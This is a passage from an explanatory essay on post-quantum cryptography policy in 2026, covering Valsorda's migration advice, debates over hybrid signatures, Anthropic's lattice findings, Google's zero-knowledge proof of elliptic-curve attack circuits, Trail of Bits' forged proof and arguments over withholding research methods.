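Much of this work has to happen anyway, though. Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, cites a NIST draft that would disallow the old public-key methods from 2035. A company that rejects his advice therefore avoids only the extra cost of finishing by 2029. That extra cost can be large, particularly for hardware makers, but it is much smaller than the cost of the whole migration, so a small chance of disaster would outweigh it in many more cases. Valsorda doesn't make this version of the argument, but I trust it more than the one about being sure.

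### What he tells engineers to do

Valsorda tells his colleagues to deploy the post-quantum cryptography they already have, which for key exchange is ML-KEM. He wants software to treat any connection without post-quantum key exchange as a possible compromise and warn the user, as OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, already does. Hardly anyone can be certain that every secret they send today will be worthless in three years. Encrypted files carry the same risk, so he planned for the file encryption tool age to warn about old-style keys and eventually refuse them.

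For signatures, he wanted engineers to put ML-DSA into the existing formats, however badly it fit. He made an exception for website certificates, because Merkle Tree Certificates were far enough along. He also saw no sense in deploying anything new that a quantum computer could break, even where no practical replacement existed, as with threshold signatures, which let several parties sign jointly. That same week he began teaching a doctoral course in Bologna, where he planned to mention RSA and elliptic curves only as legacy methods.

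### Why 128-bit encryption can stay

Valsorda tells engineers to leave conventional ciphers such as AES-128 alone. The best known quantum attack on a 128-bit key takes 2<sup>64</sup> steps, which have to run one after another. At a millionth of a second each, they would take more than half a million years, so the common belief that a quantum computer would halve the key's strength to 64 bits is mistaken.

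Adding machines speeds up a quantum search much less than an ordinary one. Splitting the work among 65,536 computers makes an ordinary search 65,536 times faster, but would make a quantum search only 256 times faster. Valsorda calculates that breaking one AES-128 key within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum computers, each with 724 logical qubits.

He adds that this takes about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> times as much computing as breaking an elliptic-curve key. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his figure for AES multiplies the steps by the number of qubits, but his figure for elliptic curves doesn't. Correcting for that lowers the ratio to roughly 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which makes no practical difference. NIST's German counterpart, the BSI, recommends AES-128 too.

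NIST's approval of AES-128 assumes that nobody finds a new weakness in AES itself. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher.

Valsorda also argues against moving to 256-bit keys just to be safe. He says that resources are finite, "churn has a cost", and needless changes would take effort away from urgent ones. He doesn't weigh such tradeoffs in his argument about 2030.

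### ML-DSA alone or a hybrid

Valsorda's most disputed advice is about new signatures. A hybrid signature combines an old and a post-quantum signature on the same message, and both must be valid. In April Valsorda wrote that hybrid authentication "makes no sense to me anymore". He told engineers to use ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, on its own. In October, Valsorda (2026) gave the same advice in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, a list of recommended defaults for developers. For key exchange, however, the list recommends a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519, an elliptic-curve method.

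He treats key exchange and signatures differently because hybrid signatures take more work. Key exchange normally uses fresh keys for each session, so nobody has to agree on how to store a combined key. Signing keys can last for years in files, certificates and security hardware, and every program that handles them has to support their format. A draft standard for combined signatures defines 18 key types. Valsorda expects engineers to waste time deciding how to handle these and present them to users.

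Valsorda had already lost time to a hybrid for encryption, which is supposed to be the easy kind of hybrid. Age gained post-quantum encryption only a few months before his April post, largely because he had waited for a standard way to combine the old and new methods. The standards group took almost two years to settle on a label for the combination and changed nothing in its design.

A hybrid signature is safer than ML-DSA alone in only one situation:

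| What an attacker can break | Old signature alone | ML-DSA alone | Hybrid of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Only the old method | Forgeable | Safe | Safe |
| Only ML-DSA | Safe | Forgeable | Safe |
| Both methods | Forgeable | Forgeable | Forgeable |

The old half would help only if somebody broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer before a code-breaking quantum computer existed. Valsorda thinks this is too unlikely to justify the delay. He again defers to others on the mathematics. Schmieg is very confident in lattices, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) has approved ML-KEM and ML-DSA for top-secret information. Lattice cryptography is also older now than elliptic-curve cryptography was when companies first deployed it.

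Some people distrust the NSA's approval because they suspect the agency of planting weaknesses in standards. Valsorda replies that the NSA would not endanger US secrets with a flaw that other countries could exploit, and that these two methods could not contain a flaw that only the NSA could use. This answers the fear of sabotage well, but it doesn't rule out an unnoticed mistake.

In thadt's Hacker News thread *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines*, a commenter called Tyyps objected that researchers have studied the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography less than the older kind. Tyyps pointed to SIDH, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys that researchers broke with an ordinary computer. HAWK, the signature scheme its designers gave up in July, is closer to ML-DSA than SIDH is, because it uses lattices. Anthropic's researchers had found the attack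 on HAWK with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the forum, reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack within a day. But HAWK relied on a newer lattice problem than ML-DSA does, so its failure is only weak evidence about ML-DSA's security.

Valsorda's test can also be used against his position on hybrids. He asks whether anyone can be sure that no code-breaking machine will exist in 2030. A supporter of hybrids can ask whether anyone is sure that ML-DSA will still be unbroken then, and a non-expert has no better grounds for being sure of that.

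He would have to reply that a hybrid carries a risk too, because it takes longer to deploy. Suppose it delayed a company's switch by six months, and there were a 3 per cent chance of Q-Day falling in that time. If the damage were similar either way, the hybrid would be worth having only if the chance of someone breaking ML-DSA on an ordinary computer before Q-Day were above 3 per cent. Nobody has a reliable figure for either chance, but engineers can find out how long the delay would be, and it varies a great deal between systems.

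Signatures also need hybrids less than encryption does. If someone breaks ML-KEM in 2035, spies can read every session they recorded that was protected by ML-KEM alone. After a break in ML-DSA, users can stop trusting it from then on, provided that they hear of the break and can update their systems. A browser can usually get an update within days, but a satellite or a car may not be able to replace the key it uses to check new software. Hybrid signatures therefore make the most sense for equipment like that and the least sense for ordinary web servers.

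Another reason for a hybrid is that new code may contain bugs. Valsorda specialises in writing and testing such code, so he is better placed to judge this risk than the physics or the mathematics. He says ML-KEM and ML-DSA are much easier to implement securely than the older methods, and he expects very few bugs.

In April, he made one exception, for systems that can already require several signatures from separate keys. These systems can require one old signature and one ML-DSA signature without a new combined format. His objection to hybrids is therefore mainly to the time and complexity they add.

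### Anthropic's lattice disclosure

Anthropic published four mathematical papers on lattices on 30 November 2026. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which have a regular pattern that makes cryptography faster and more compact. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices.

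Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Google estimates that breaking an elliptic-curve key would take about 2<sup>26</sup>.

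The result matters to theorists because it means that if designers strengthened the standards by enlarging each structured block of the lattice, resistance to quantum attack would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. In practice, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each block at the same modest size and gain strength by adding more blocks. The method has an advantage on enormous blocks but is at present hopeless on small ones. Knodel (2026) explains in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a standard that relies on it.

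CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic still rates both standards among the strongest public-key methods available. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the company as saying the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

### What it does to the case for hybrids

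The new attack on lattices is a weak argument for the usual hybrids, which pair ML-DSA with an elliptic curve. The attack needs a quantum computer, and any machine that could run it could break the elliptic curve far more easily, so the attacker could forge both signatures.

CIRG encourages hybrids that combine methods with different mathematical foundations. To protect against a quantum attack on lattices, the second method would also have to resist quantum computers. Hash-based signatures, which NIST has also standardised, are one candidate, but they are usually even larger than ML-DSA signatures. CIRG also recommends the highest security level that each application can support, while Valsorda recommends the smallest version of ML-DSA, which he says has a little margin against minor advances.

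Valsorda's bet depends more on attacks that run on ordinary computers. Anthropic reported no improvement in such attacks against any mainstream lattice system, which supports him. However, CIRG mentions in a footnote that other researchers recently used a theoretical result from OpenAI to find attacks of this kind on structured lattices. It describes their advantage as slight and doesn't suggest that they threaten the standards. They do show that non-quantum attacks are improving too, and a hybrid would help if such attacks ever broke ML-DSA before Q-Day.

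Two days after the disclosure, Valsorda (2026) called the lattice result "completely theoretical" in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He finds it reassuring that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that "this is the best they found". The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how hard the companies had tried. CIRG has asked them to publish what they attempted, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent.

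Other specialists also saw no reason to abandon lattices, though they differed on what to do next. *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), from the security consultancy Latacora, tells developers to use ML-DSA if they can and to list every place where they would have to replace a broken method. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, was more cautious about new deployments and advised those planning them to watch for guidance from standards bodies. Ryan told existing users to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change was a greater risk than the new attack. CIRG recommends continuing the move to lattices, since delay would leave people relying on methods that are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

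### Doubts about the old half

The older algorithm in a hybrid scheme may have become weaker too. The unnamed discoveries behind the US agencies' 2 December warning came from AI companies. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's accompanying guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and X25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies reported no advance in quantum hardware.

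His main clue is a list of methods that the NSA wants operators to look for. The list includes 256-bit curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed methods had approval for US national security systems, so the list could have looked the same without any new discovery. The anoni.net community cites the security firm Bitsight, which sees the list as an aid to finding old cryptography and not as a sign that anyone has broken it.

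The guidance also fits Valsorda's reading better because it allows some older systems to use 2,048-bit RSA, which cryptographers normally rate as slightly weaker than P-256 against ordinary computers. Latacora agrees that the common 256-bit curves are probably the ones affected. Constantin (2026) reports in The Next Web that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, includes RSA among the methods at risk.

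In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of what Valsorda had inferred. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not say which methods are affected, so his conclusion about 256-bit curves remains a guess.

If he is right, browsers that use X25519 with ML-KEM still keep their sessions secret, but ML-KEM alone would have protected them equally well. A signature that combined ML-DSA with a 256-bit curve would likewise depend almost entirely on ML-DSA. Pairing ML-DSA with RSA or P-384 would give better protection if ML-DSA were broken, at least until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

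In December, Valsorda nevertheless advised administrators to update OpenSSH and switch to a new type of login key with a hybrid signature, which combines ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519, one of the 256-bit methods he distrusts. He doesn't explain the choice, but OpenSSH already supports the combined key, so using it requires no further work on standards. The advice is therefore easier to reconcile with his April complaint about lost time than with his statement that hybrid authentication makes no sense.

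## Symbolic Software's advice to act on incomplete evidence

Valsorda relied on what physicists and cryptographers were saying. A few days before his April post, Symbolic Software, a small consultancy, had given similar advice after going through Google's evidence and listing its gaps. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi founded the firm in Paris in 2017, and it reviews the design of cryptographic systems for clients. According to its *About the practice*, it has had more than 300 engagements, including a review of the password manager 1Password.

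On 2 April, in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, Symbolic Software told all its clients to design new systems as "post-quantum native", meaning built around ML-KEM and ML-DSA from the start. The firm thought this advice was "probably correct", and admitted that this was a lower standard than cryptographers normally work to. It considered Google's paper a strong signal but not conclusive evidence.

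### What the proof established

Because Google had withheld its circuits, outsiders could not check the resource totals by examining the design. The zero-knowledge proof replaces part of that check. It covers a single component, which the full attack runs 28 times and which accounts for most of the resources required. Babbush and colleagues wrote a public checking program that takes the secret component as input. The proof shows that the program ran as written and that the component passed.

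The program uses an ordinary computer to simulate the component on 9,024 test inputs and compares each result with the right answer. Google's team could not choose easy inputs, because the program derives them from the component's own file with a hash function, which turns any file into random-looking output. Changing one character of the file would produce a completely different set of tests. The program also checks that the component stays within its size limits, which are 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million resource-intensive elementary gates in the version of the attack that uses fewer qubits.

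Suppose the component gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of all possible inputs. Its chance of passing one random test would be below 0.99, and its chance of passing two would be below 0.99 × 0.99. Its chance of passing all of them would be at most

0.99<sup>9,024</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−130</sup>,

which is less than one in 10<sup>39</sup>.

That may look like far more certainty than anyone needs, but a dishonest team would have more than one try. It could keep making harmless changes to a faulty component, getting new tests each time, until one version happened to pass. At odds of one in 2<sup>130</sup> it would never get there. It might well succeed with a component that was wrong less often:

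| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 1 in 10<sup>39</sup> |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | About 41% |

The tests therefore can't show that the component is perfect. Babbush and colleagues don't need it to be, because the attack tolerates occasional errors. They say that if the component made errors in 1 per cent of cases, the attack would fail at most 1 per cent of the time, and an attacker could run it again.

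The bound also holds only if the hash function's output is as good as random and the checking program has no bugs. The first version had bugs that could let a false proof through, and Babbush and colleagues fixed them in April. The proof system itself also relies on elliptic curves, so somebody with a code-breaking quantum computer could forge a proof, a limitation they call ironic.

### What it left unproved

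The proof covers only one component of the attack. To reach the published totals, Babbush and colleagues multiply that component's gate count by 28 and add the gates needed for the remaining steps. Twenty-eight runs at 2.7 million gates each come to about 76 million, which leaves about 14 million for the other steps within the stated limit of 90 million. Babbush and colleagues describe the other steps as common to all recent work on the problem. Symbolic Software finds this reasonable but notes that the proof would not reveal a mistake in those steps.

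The firm also wanted a fuller account of how small errors in the component would add up over the whole attack. As a rough estimate based on Google's rule, if each of the 28 runs added at most 1 per cent to the chance of failure, the attack would fail at most 28 per cent of the time. An attacker would sometimes have to repeat the attack, which would take longer but wouldn't require a bigger machine. A formal analysis would still be useful, but it is unlikely to change anybody's plans.

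Hardware is a much larger gap. PQShield's *Improved Quantum Attacks on Elliptic Curves* (2026), by two cryptographers at a company that sells post-quantum products, divides the path to an attack into four steps: building good physical qubits, combining them into logical qubits, finding an efficient algorithm, and using it against real systems. PQShield places Google's paper at the last two steps. The proof covers only the main part of the algorithm.

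Google's figure of 500,000 physical qubits depends on an error rate of one in 1,000 and a flat chip where each qubit connects to four neighbours. The running time of minutes also depends on control electronics that react within 10 microseconds. Symbolic Software notes that engineers have reached such error rates only on small systems, and that wiring, cooling and interference between qubits all get harder to manage as the chip grows. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, says the best programmable devices have hundreds of qubits with roughly that error rate.

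The first public questions came from cryptographers on a NIST mailing list. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Simon (2026) asked whether anyone had independently reviewed the result. Marin Ivezic replied that the proof made the circuit claims checkable, but that the engineering gap was "huge". Ivezic estimated that the longest logical calculation run on any hardware had used roughly 10,000 operations. Google's attack needs about 70 million gates, about 7,000 times as many.

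### Two ways of getting the date wrong

Symbolic Software gave its advice despite these gaps because it considered moving too late a worse mistake than moving too early. A client who moves too early takes on engineering work, larger keys and signatures, and the risks of newer code. The firm calls these drawbacks real but recoverable. If a client moves too late, attackers can compute private keys, forge signatures and read the traffic they have recorded. Replacing the keys afterwards would not make that data secret again.

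Valsorda used a similar argument when he asked sceptics to show that the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2030 was below 1 per cent. Symbolic Software names no threshold, but its argument depends on one. Moving early pays on average if the extra cost is less than the loss from moving late multiplied by the chance that a machine arrives before a later migration would finish. If the loss would be 50 times the extra cost, for example, any chance above 2 per cent is enough.

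The firm gives no figure for any of the three, but it says the arrival of a code-breaking machine within the working life of systems designed today has gone from a worst-case assumption to a "median-case projection". This is the weakest claim in the post, because neither Google's paper nor the firm gives a forecast of when such a machine will be built. The paper only reduced the number of qubits an attack would need.

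Craig Gidney, who found the improvement behind Google's component, has since been more specific. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) considers a code-breaking machine "within years" possible, meaning a chance above 10 per cent, but not likely, which would mean a chance above 50 per cent. Gidney thinks this possibility is reason enough for anyone who works in security to move early. At 10 per cent, moving early is worthwhile if being late would do more than ten times as much harm as the extra work. Gidney shows no calculation either, but a rough probability is enough when the two harms differ widely.

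### What moving early costs

The firm limited its recommendation to systems that are still in design, and the argument is strongest there. Engineers who are building a new system have to choose, write and test some kind of cryptography anyway, so the extra cost of choosing the post-quantum kind is fairly small. Most of what remains is size. Kobeissi (2026), in *Post-Quantum Migration Playbook*, gives these figures for common choices:

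| Purpose | Method | Public key | Reply or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a key | X25519 (old) | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| Signing | Ed25519 (old) | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Signing | ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |

Two extra kilobytes make little difference at the start of a video call, but they matter a good deal to a battery-powered sensor that sends a few bytes an hour, or to a blockchain that stores every signature permanently. Narula (2026), in *Bitcoin and quantum computing*, writes that switching Bitcoin carries overhead and risk, and that someone who puts the danger at practically zero has an understandable reason not to switch. Narula relies on trusted experts to judge how likely the danger is.

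Changing an existing system takes far longer. Kobeissi allows 3 to 6 months for design, 9 to 18 for building, 2 to 4 for audits and 6 to 12 for a gradual release. He puts the total at 18 to 36 months, slightly less than the sum of these stages. The April post gave no general advice for these systems and offered guidance only "on a per-engagement basis", meaning as a paid service. The free playbook, published in May, recommends that organisations start now if, for instance, their data must stay secret beyond 2030 or their signatures must remain valid for more than a decade.

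Symbolic Software earns its income from such reviews and invites readers of its free playbook to get in touch about their own systems (Symbolic Software, 2026). The firm therefore profits when clients think the matter is urgent, which is a reason to be wary of its unsupported "median-case" claim. This motive doesn't cast doubt on the firm's list of gaps in Google's evidence, because the list makes its services harder to sell.

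Some of the harm from moving early cannot be undone. Kobeissi's playbook lists faults his firm has found in post-quantum software. The most common is code whose running time depends on secret values, so an attacker who measures that time can learn something about those values. In one messaging system, a timing fault left some new conversations with only the old protection, even though both sides supported the new one. A fault that leaks a key today, or a mathematical break of ML-KEM, would expose data as permanently as a quantum computer would in 2035. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys too new to use without an older method alongside them.

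A hybrid answers most of this objection, but Symbolic Software recommends hybrids only where a system has to work with older ones. That condition is odd, because an older system that supports only X25519 can't complete a hybrid exchange either, so the two sides have to fall back on X25519 alone. A hybrid protects against a failure of ML-KEM, and a new system needs that protection as much as any other. Kobeissi describes this protection accurately in the playbook and agrees with ANSSI about the transition period, yet he keeps the condition. The firm could fairly call an early move recoverable if it told clients to use a hybrid for key agreement in new systems too.

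### Whether it would justify acting on any alarm

Suppose a stranger announces a secret attack on ML-KEM and offers no evidence. If the claim is false, clients who abandon ML-KEM will waste some engineering work. If it is true, clients who keep ML-KEM will lose their data for good. Clients who compare only the size of these losses should drop ML-KEM, the method that Symbolic Software has just recommended. By the same reasoning, they should drop its replacement if a second stranger makes the same claim about it.

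An announcement without evidence barely raises the probability that an attack works, since anyone can make one, so it is a weak reason to switch to a less tested method, which has dangers of its own. Google's claim had much more support. Shor's algorithm has been public since 1994, and Google's proof covers the part of the calculation that needs the most computing resources. On the NIST list, Simon usually doubted attacks when the details were withheld and no large enough computer existed, but he took this one more seriously because of who wrote the paper and because Google had set its own 2029 deadline. Marcel Tiepelt found the numbers unsurprising because a 2025 paper on RSA, published with its details, had reached totals of similar size.

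Symbolic Software recognizes this danger and distinguishes caution as a design principle from caution as an "epistemic shortcut", by which it means citing uncertainty to avoid examining the evidence. It also asks cryptographers to agree on how much evidence different kinds of decision require, but doesn't suggest an answer. Its argument implies that a step needs less evidence the easier it is to take and to reverse. Google's paper is ample reason to put hybrid key agreement into a new product, but a bank should want better evidence about quantum hardware before it shuts out every customer with old software.

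### Claims that outsiders can check only in part

The firm worries more broadly about what would happen if other teams copied Google's way of publishing. When cryptographers publish an attack in full, anyone can refute it, improve it or find a flaw in the reasoning around it. A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders confirm only the statement the team chose to prove. They can't tell whether a simple change would further reduce the resources the attack needs, which defenders would want to know. People would be making decisions about critical systems based on claims that nobody outside the team can fully audit. Symbolic Software considers Google's team very credible, but thinks a norm has to be judged with everyone who might invoke it in mind.

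Babbush and Neven were instead comparing the proof with unsupported estimates, which they worried could undermine confidence in a cryptocurrency and so "represent an attack on the system" in themselves. The proof leaves readers much less to take on trust than a bare number does. Ivezic argued that the proof is arguably stronger than peer review for this kind of claim. That is fair for the gate counts and test results, since a reviewer could easily miss an error in a long design. Reviewers are better at questioning assumptions, and they can still do that here because Google's paper states its hardware assumptions openly.

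In this case the harm was small and temporary. Symbolic Software had asked other teams to reproduce the estimates so that a worldwide migration would not depend on a result only one team could verify. By June, a researcher in France had published a design with similar resource requirements. The precedent is more worrying if a company proves something minor and advertises something major, or proves nothing. The US agencies' December warning included no proof or list of affected methods, so administrators had far less information than Google had given them in March.

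## Trail of Bits' forged proof and the dispute over withholding the method

Symbolic Software worried that people would come to rely on claims that outsiders could only partly audit. On 17 April 2026, seventeen days after Google announced its paper, the security firm Trail of Bits released its own zero-knowledge proof, a forgery that appeared to beat Google's result by a wide margin. Google's original checking program accepted the forgery.

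Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* lists the forged figures beside the real ones. Both sets describe the single component that Google's proof covers, not the whole attack.

| Upper limit stated in the proof | Google, version with fewer gates | Google, version with fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
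| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Anyone who knew the subject could recognize the forgery because it claimed an algorithm with zero Toffoli gates. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that such an algorithm could not perform the required logical operations. But Trail of Bits describes the proof itself as "cryptographically indistinguishable" from one based on a real improvement, so a forger who claimed a modest gain might have fooled specialists too.

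Errors in Google's checking program had made the forgery possible. Trail of Bits had not found a better quantum attack and did not claim to have. Google fixed the errors, and the firm says Google's scientific claim is unaffected. Sophie Schmieg had introduced Keegan Ryan, who led the work, to four of the Google authors, and he was in touch with them before publishing. The current version of Google's paper has the same date as Trail of Bits' announcement.

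### What a valid proof depends on

Google's proof system was reliable, but the program it ran was faulty. The proof guaranteed that the program had run as written, but not that it tested what its authors meant it to test. Similarly, a notary can truthfully certify that a grocer's scale showed 20 kilograms for a sack of flour, but if the scale is faulty, the sack may be light.

Because of the fault, a team with no such circuit could have produced an equally valid proof, so until the fix, Google's proof added almost nothing to its word. This did not make Google's claim false. Most readers did not know about the fault at the time. Marin Ivezic, who in early April had called the proof arguably stronger than peer review, was much less favorable later in the year. In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Ivezic (2026) writes that such a proof shifts trust from expertise in the subject to the quality of the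 software, "and the software had holes".

Trail of Bits similarly concludes that readers of a zero-knowledge proof trust programming languages, compilers, proof systems and the cryptographers who understand them, instead of relying on the judgement of scientific experts as they would with an ordinary paper. A physicist could therefore be fully satisfied with the quantum side of Google's paper and still miss the fault, because finding it required a software security specialist.

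The forgery also exposed the danger of baseless estimates shaking confidence in cryptocurrencies, which Google had been trying to avoid. A false estimate with a valid proof could have done more damage than one without a proof, and Trail of Bits points out that the fix stops anyone from using Google's program to spread fear that way.

But Google had published the checking program with thorough instructions, which Ryan says is the only reason the errors could be found. If Google had kept the program secret along with the circuits, the errors would probably still be there.

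### Why Google kept its circuits back

Babbush and colleagues modeled their decision to withhold the circuits on a practice from software security. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately and waits to announce it publicly until the maker has had time to fix it. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, has an international standard, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, follows a version with strict deadlines.

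Embargoes on ordinary software flaws typically last a few months at most. Researchers often wait longer when the fix involves hardware, operating systems or technical standards. Babbush and colleagues argue that elliptic-curve cryptography belongs in the second group, because many systems depend on it and replacing it is slow. They conclude that withholding the circuits is consistent with what security researchers already do.

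The comparison to an embargo is looser than they suggest. An embargo normally ends, and Google set no date for releasing the circuits. During an embargo, the software maker also receives the details privately, because its engineers need them to write the fix. Nobody needs Google's circuits to replace an elliptic curve with ML-DSA, because the replacement is the same however efficient the attack is. This helps Google's case because defenders lost little of practical use, but it also narrows that case to the possibility that the circuits might help somebody who one day has a machine to run them on.

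Gidney, the co-author who found the improvement about a year before June 2026, says the plan was to publish it in the usual way, as with earlier results, but there was "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". The concern was that if a code-breaking machine could exist within years, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and details of the attack might help attackers more than defenders. Google published the proof as a compromise. Gidney admits to having needed little persuading, having always wanted to publish one.

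Google may also have withheld the method to keep it from competitors. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether the company was just protecting its intellectual property, and Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) mentions that competitors, as well as bad actors, might find the concealed details useful. Google's stated reasons concern only attackers. It could have had both motives, but a purely commercial one is hard to reconcile with what happened next, when Gidney congratulated the outsider who matched the circuits and called for open publication.

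### What Oratomic said and left out

Oratomic's reasons are less clear. Its team's remarks to TIME about publishing responsibly suggest a concern about misuse, but the company's public statement accompanying the paper mostly defends publishing. According to Ivezic, Oratomic argued that withholding the results would slow the whole field, and that credible numbers give researchers, industry and governments a shared reference point in place of speculation.

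Ivezic's description of this as "full openness" is too generous. Quanta Magazine reports that a few important details remain vague, notably error-correction steps behind the team's most optimistic projections, so outside researchers struggle to evaluate them fully. The team is holding those steps for a later paper, possibly out of caution, out of commercial interest, or because the work was not ready to publish.

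Google announced that it was withholding its method and offered a proof in its place. Oratomic withheld less but offered no proof for the missing parts. Oratomic's approach is worse for outsiders trying to check the fastest versions of its machine, though it drew much less argument.

### The case for publishing

Scott Aaronson heard about Google's plan before the announcement and thought of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In 1940 they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need but did not publish the result, although researchers had been openly publishing the latest fission results only a year earlier. Aaronson wondered whether quantum computing was about to make a similar shift from open publication to secrecy.

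The cryptographers and security specialists whom Aaronson most respects pushed back strongly. They said their field had decades of experience with the question, "and the answer is that you publish". They added that if publication frightened people who were still using vulnerable systems, perhaps that was necessary.

Aaronson had received the same response from the cryptographer Nadia Heninger over the "Pinnacle" estimate for breaking RSA. He writes in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that Heninger told him cryptographers had debated this for decades and had firmly settled on open publication after a waiting period, often of 90 days. She did not think even a full break of RSA-2048 would change the basic principles. Her response moved Aaronson towards thinking that groups with further improvements should probably just disclose them. Babbush and colleagues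 cite Aaronson's changes of mind as a sign of how unsettled the question is.

Under Aaronson's post on the March papers, a reader called asdf approved of a remark the cryptographer Matthew Green had made to Quanta. In asdf's own words, the algorithm is for a computer that is "at best years away from existing, so I'd say publish".

The fission comparison fails in one important way. By publishing, Frisch and Peierls would have alerted a hostile government to a weapon it might not have known was feasible. But every government interested in quantum computers has long known about Shor's algorithm. Ordinary organisations can also protect themselves by changing their cryptography, and they will do so sooner if they know the danger is closer.

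But that is an argument for publishing the totals, which Google did. The figure "fewer than 500,000 physical qubits" is enough to alarm a bank, which would learn nothing more from a circuit diagram. The case for releasing the circuits has to depend on what other researchers can do with them. Trail of Bits makes this case, arguing that later work usually builds on papers that others can replicate. A team that hides its method is also betting that nobody else will soon find it, and that nobody outside the team could improve it.

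The argument in asdf's comment also has a gap. The lack of a machine today does not make publication harmless, because the design will still be available when somebody builds one. Publication is harmless if the world has replaced its old cryptography by then, or if attackers would have found the design anyway. Good evidence for the second condition appeared within two months.

### Reproduced by 1 June

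On 1 June 2026, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the Inria centre in Rennes, France, published a design with almost the same requirements as Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports about 1.5 per cent more logical qubits and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher also released his code. He writes that he follows earlier work in making the result "fully reproducible", and that Google's arguments for secrecy are outside the paper's scope.

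Gidney confirmed the match the same day and congratulated him on being first. Bischoff writes that Google's algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Gidney, who knows the algorithm, says it stayed secret for almost exactly two months. By September the open contest behind *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had reported lower figures than both Google's and Schrottenloher's, although the three don't count resources in quite the same way.

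Gidney writes that the Google team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year", partly because its earlier papers had already revealed a good deal. Gidney also thinks that publishing a proof while withholding the method would fail in future cases where a team had left no such clues.

Keeping a result secret attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field compared with the rest of computer science, so a famous hidden result could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Gidney mentions that a public competition on the same calculation was being set up as a direct result of Google's paper.

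Schrottenloher is a poor example of this effect, though. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that Schrottenloher also co-authored the design by Chevignard and colleagues, which used very few qubits but far too many gates. He was already an expert on this exact problem and hardly needed Google to draw his attention to it.

Gidney's next reason fits him better, which is that researchers often waste most of their effort on approaches that lead nowhere, and search differently once they know a solution exists. Gidney recalls George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. By announcing its totals, Google showed rivals both that they could do better and by how much. Defenders needed the same totals, and Google had no way to give them to defenders without also giving them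 to rivals.

Aaronson had predicted on his blog that other groups might need only a short time to find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. The commenter asdf had recalled a 2017 case in which researchers announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic product without giving the details, and someone else worked out the attack within a week.

The remaining reason is the authors' safety. A zero-knowledge proof hides the method but reveals who knows it, so a criminal or a government would know whom to threaten. Gidney thinks that once code-breaking machines exist, it would be "idiotic" to publish a proof that only you knew how to drastically reduce the resources an attack needs. Few people would have a reason to threaten anyone while no such machine exists. The risk would be greater for a discovery made closer to Q-Day, when the case for withholding the method would also be strongest.

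### How much time the secrecy bought

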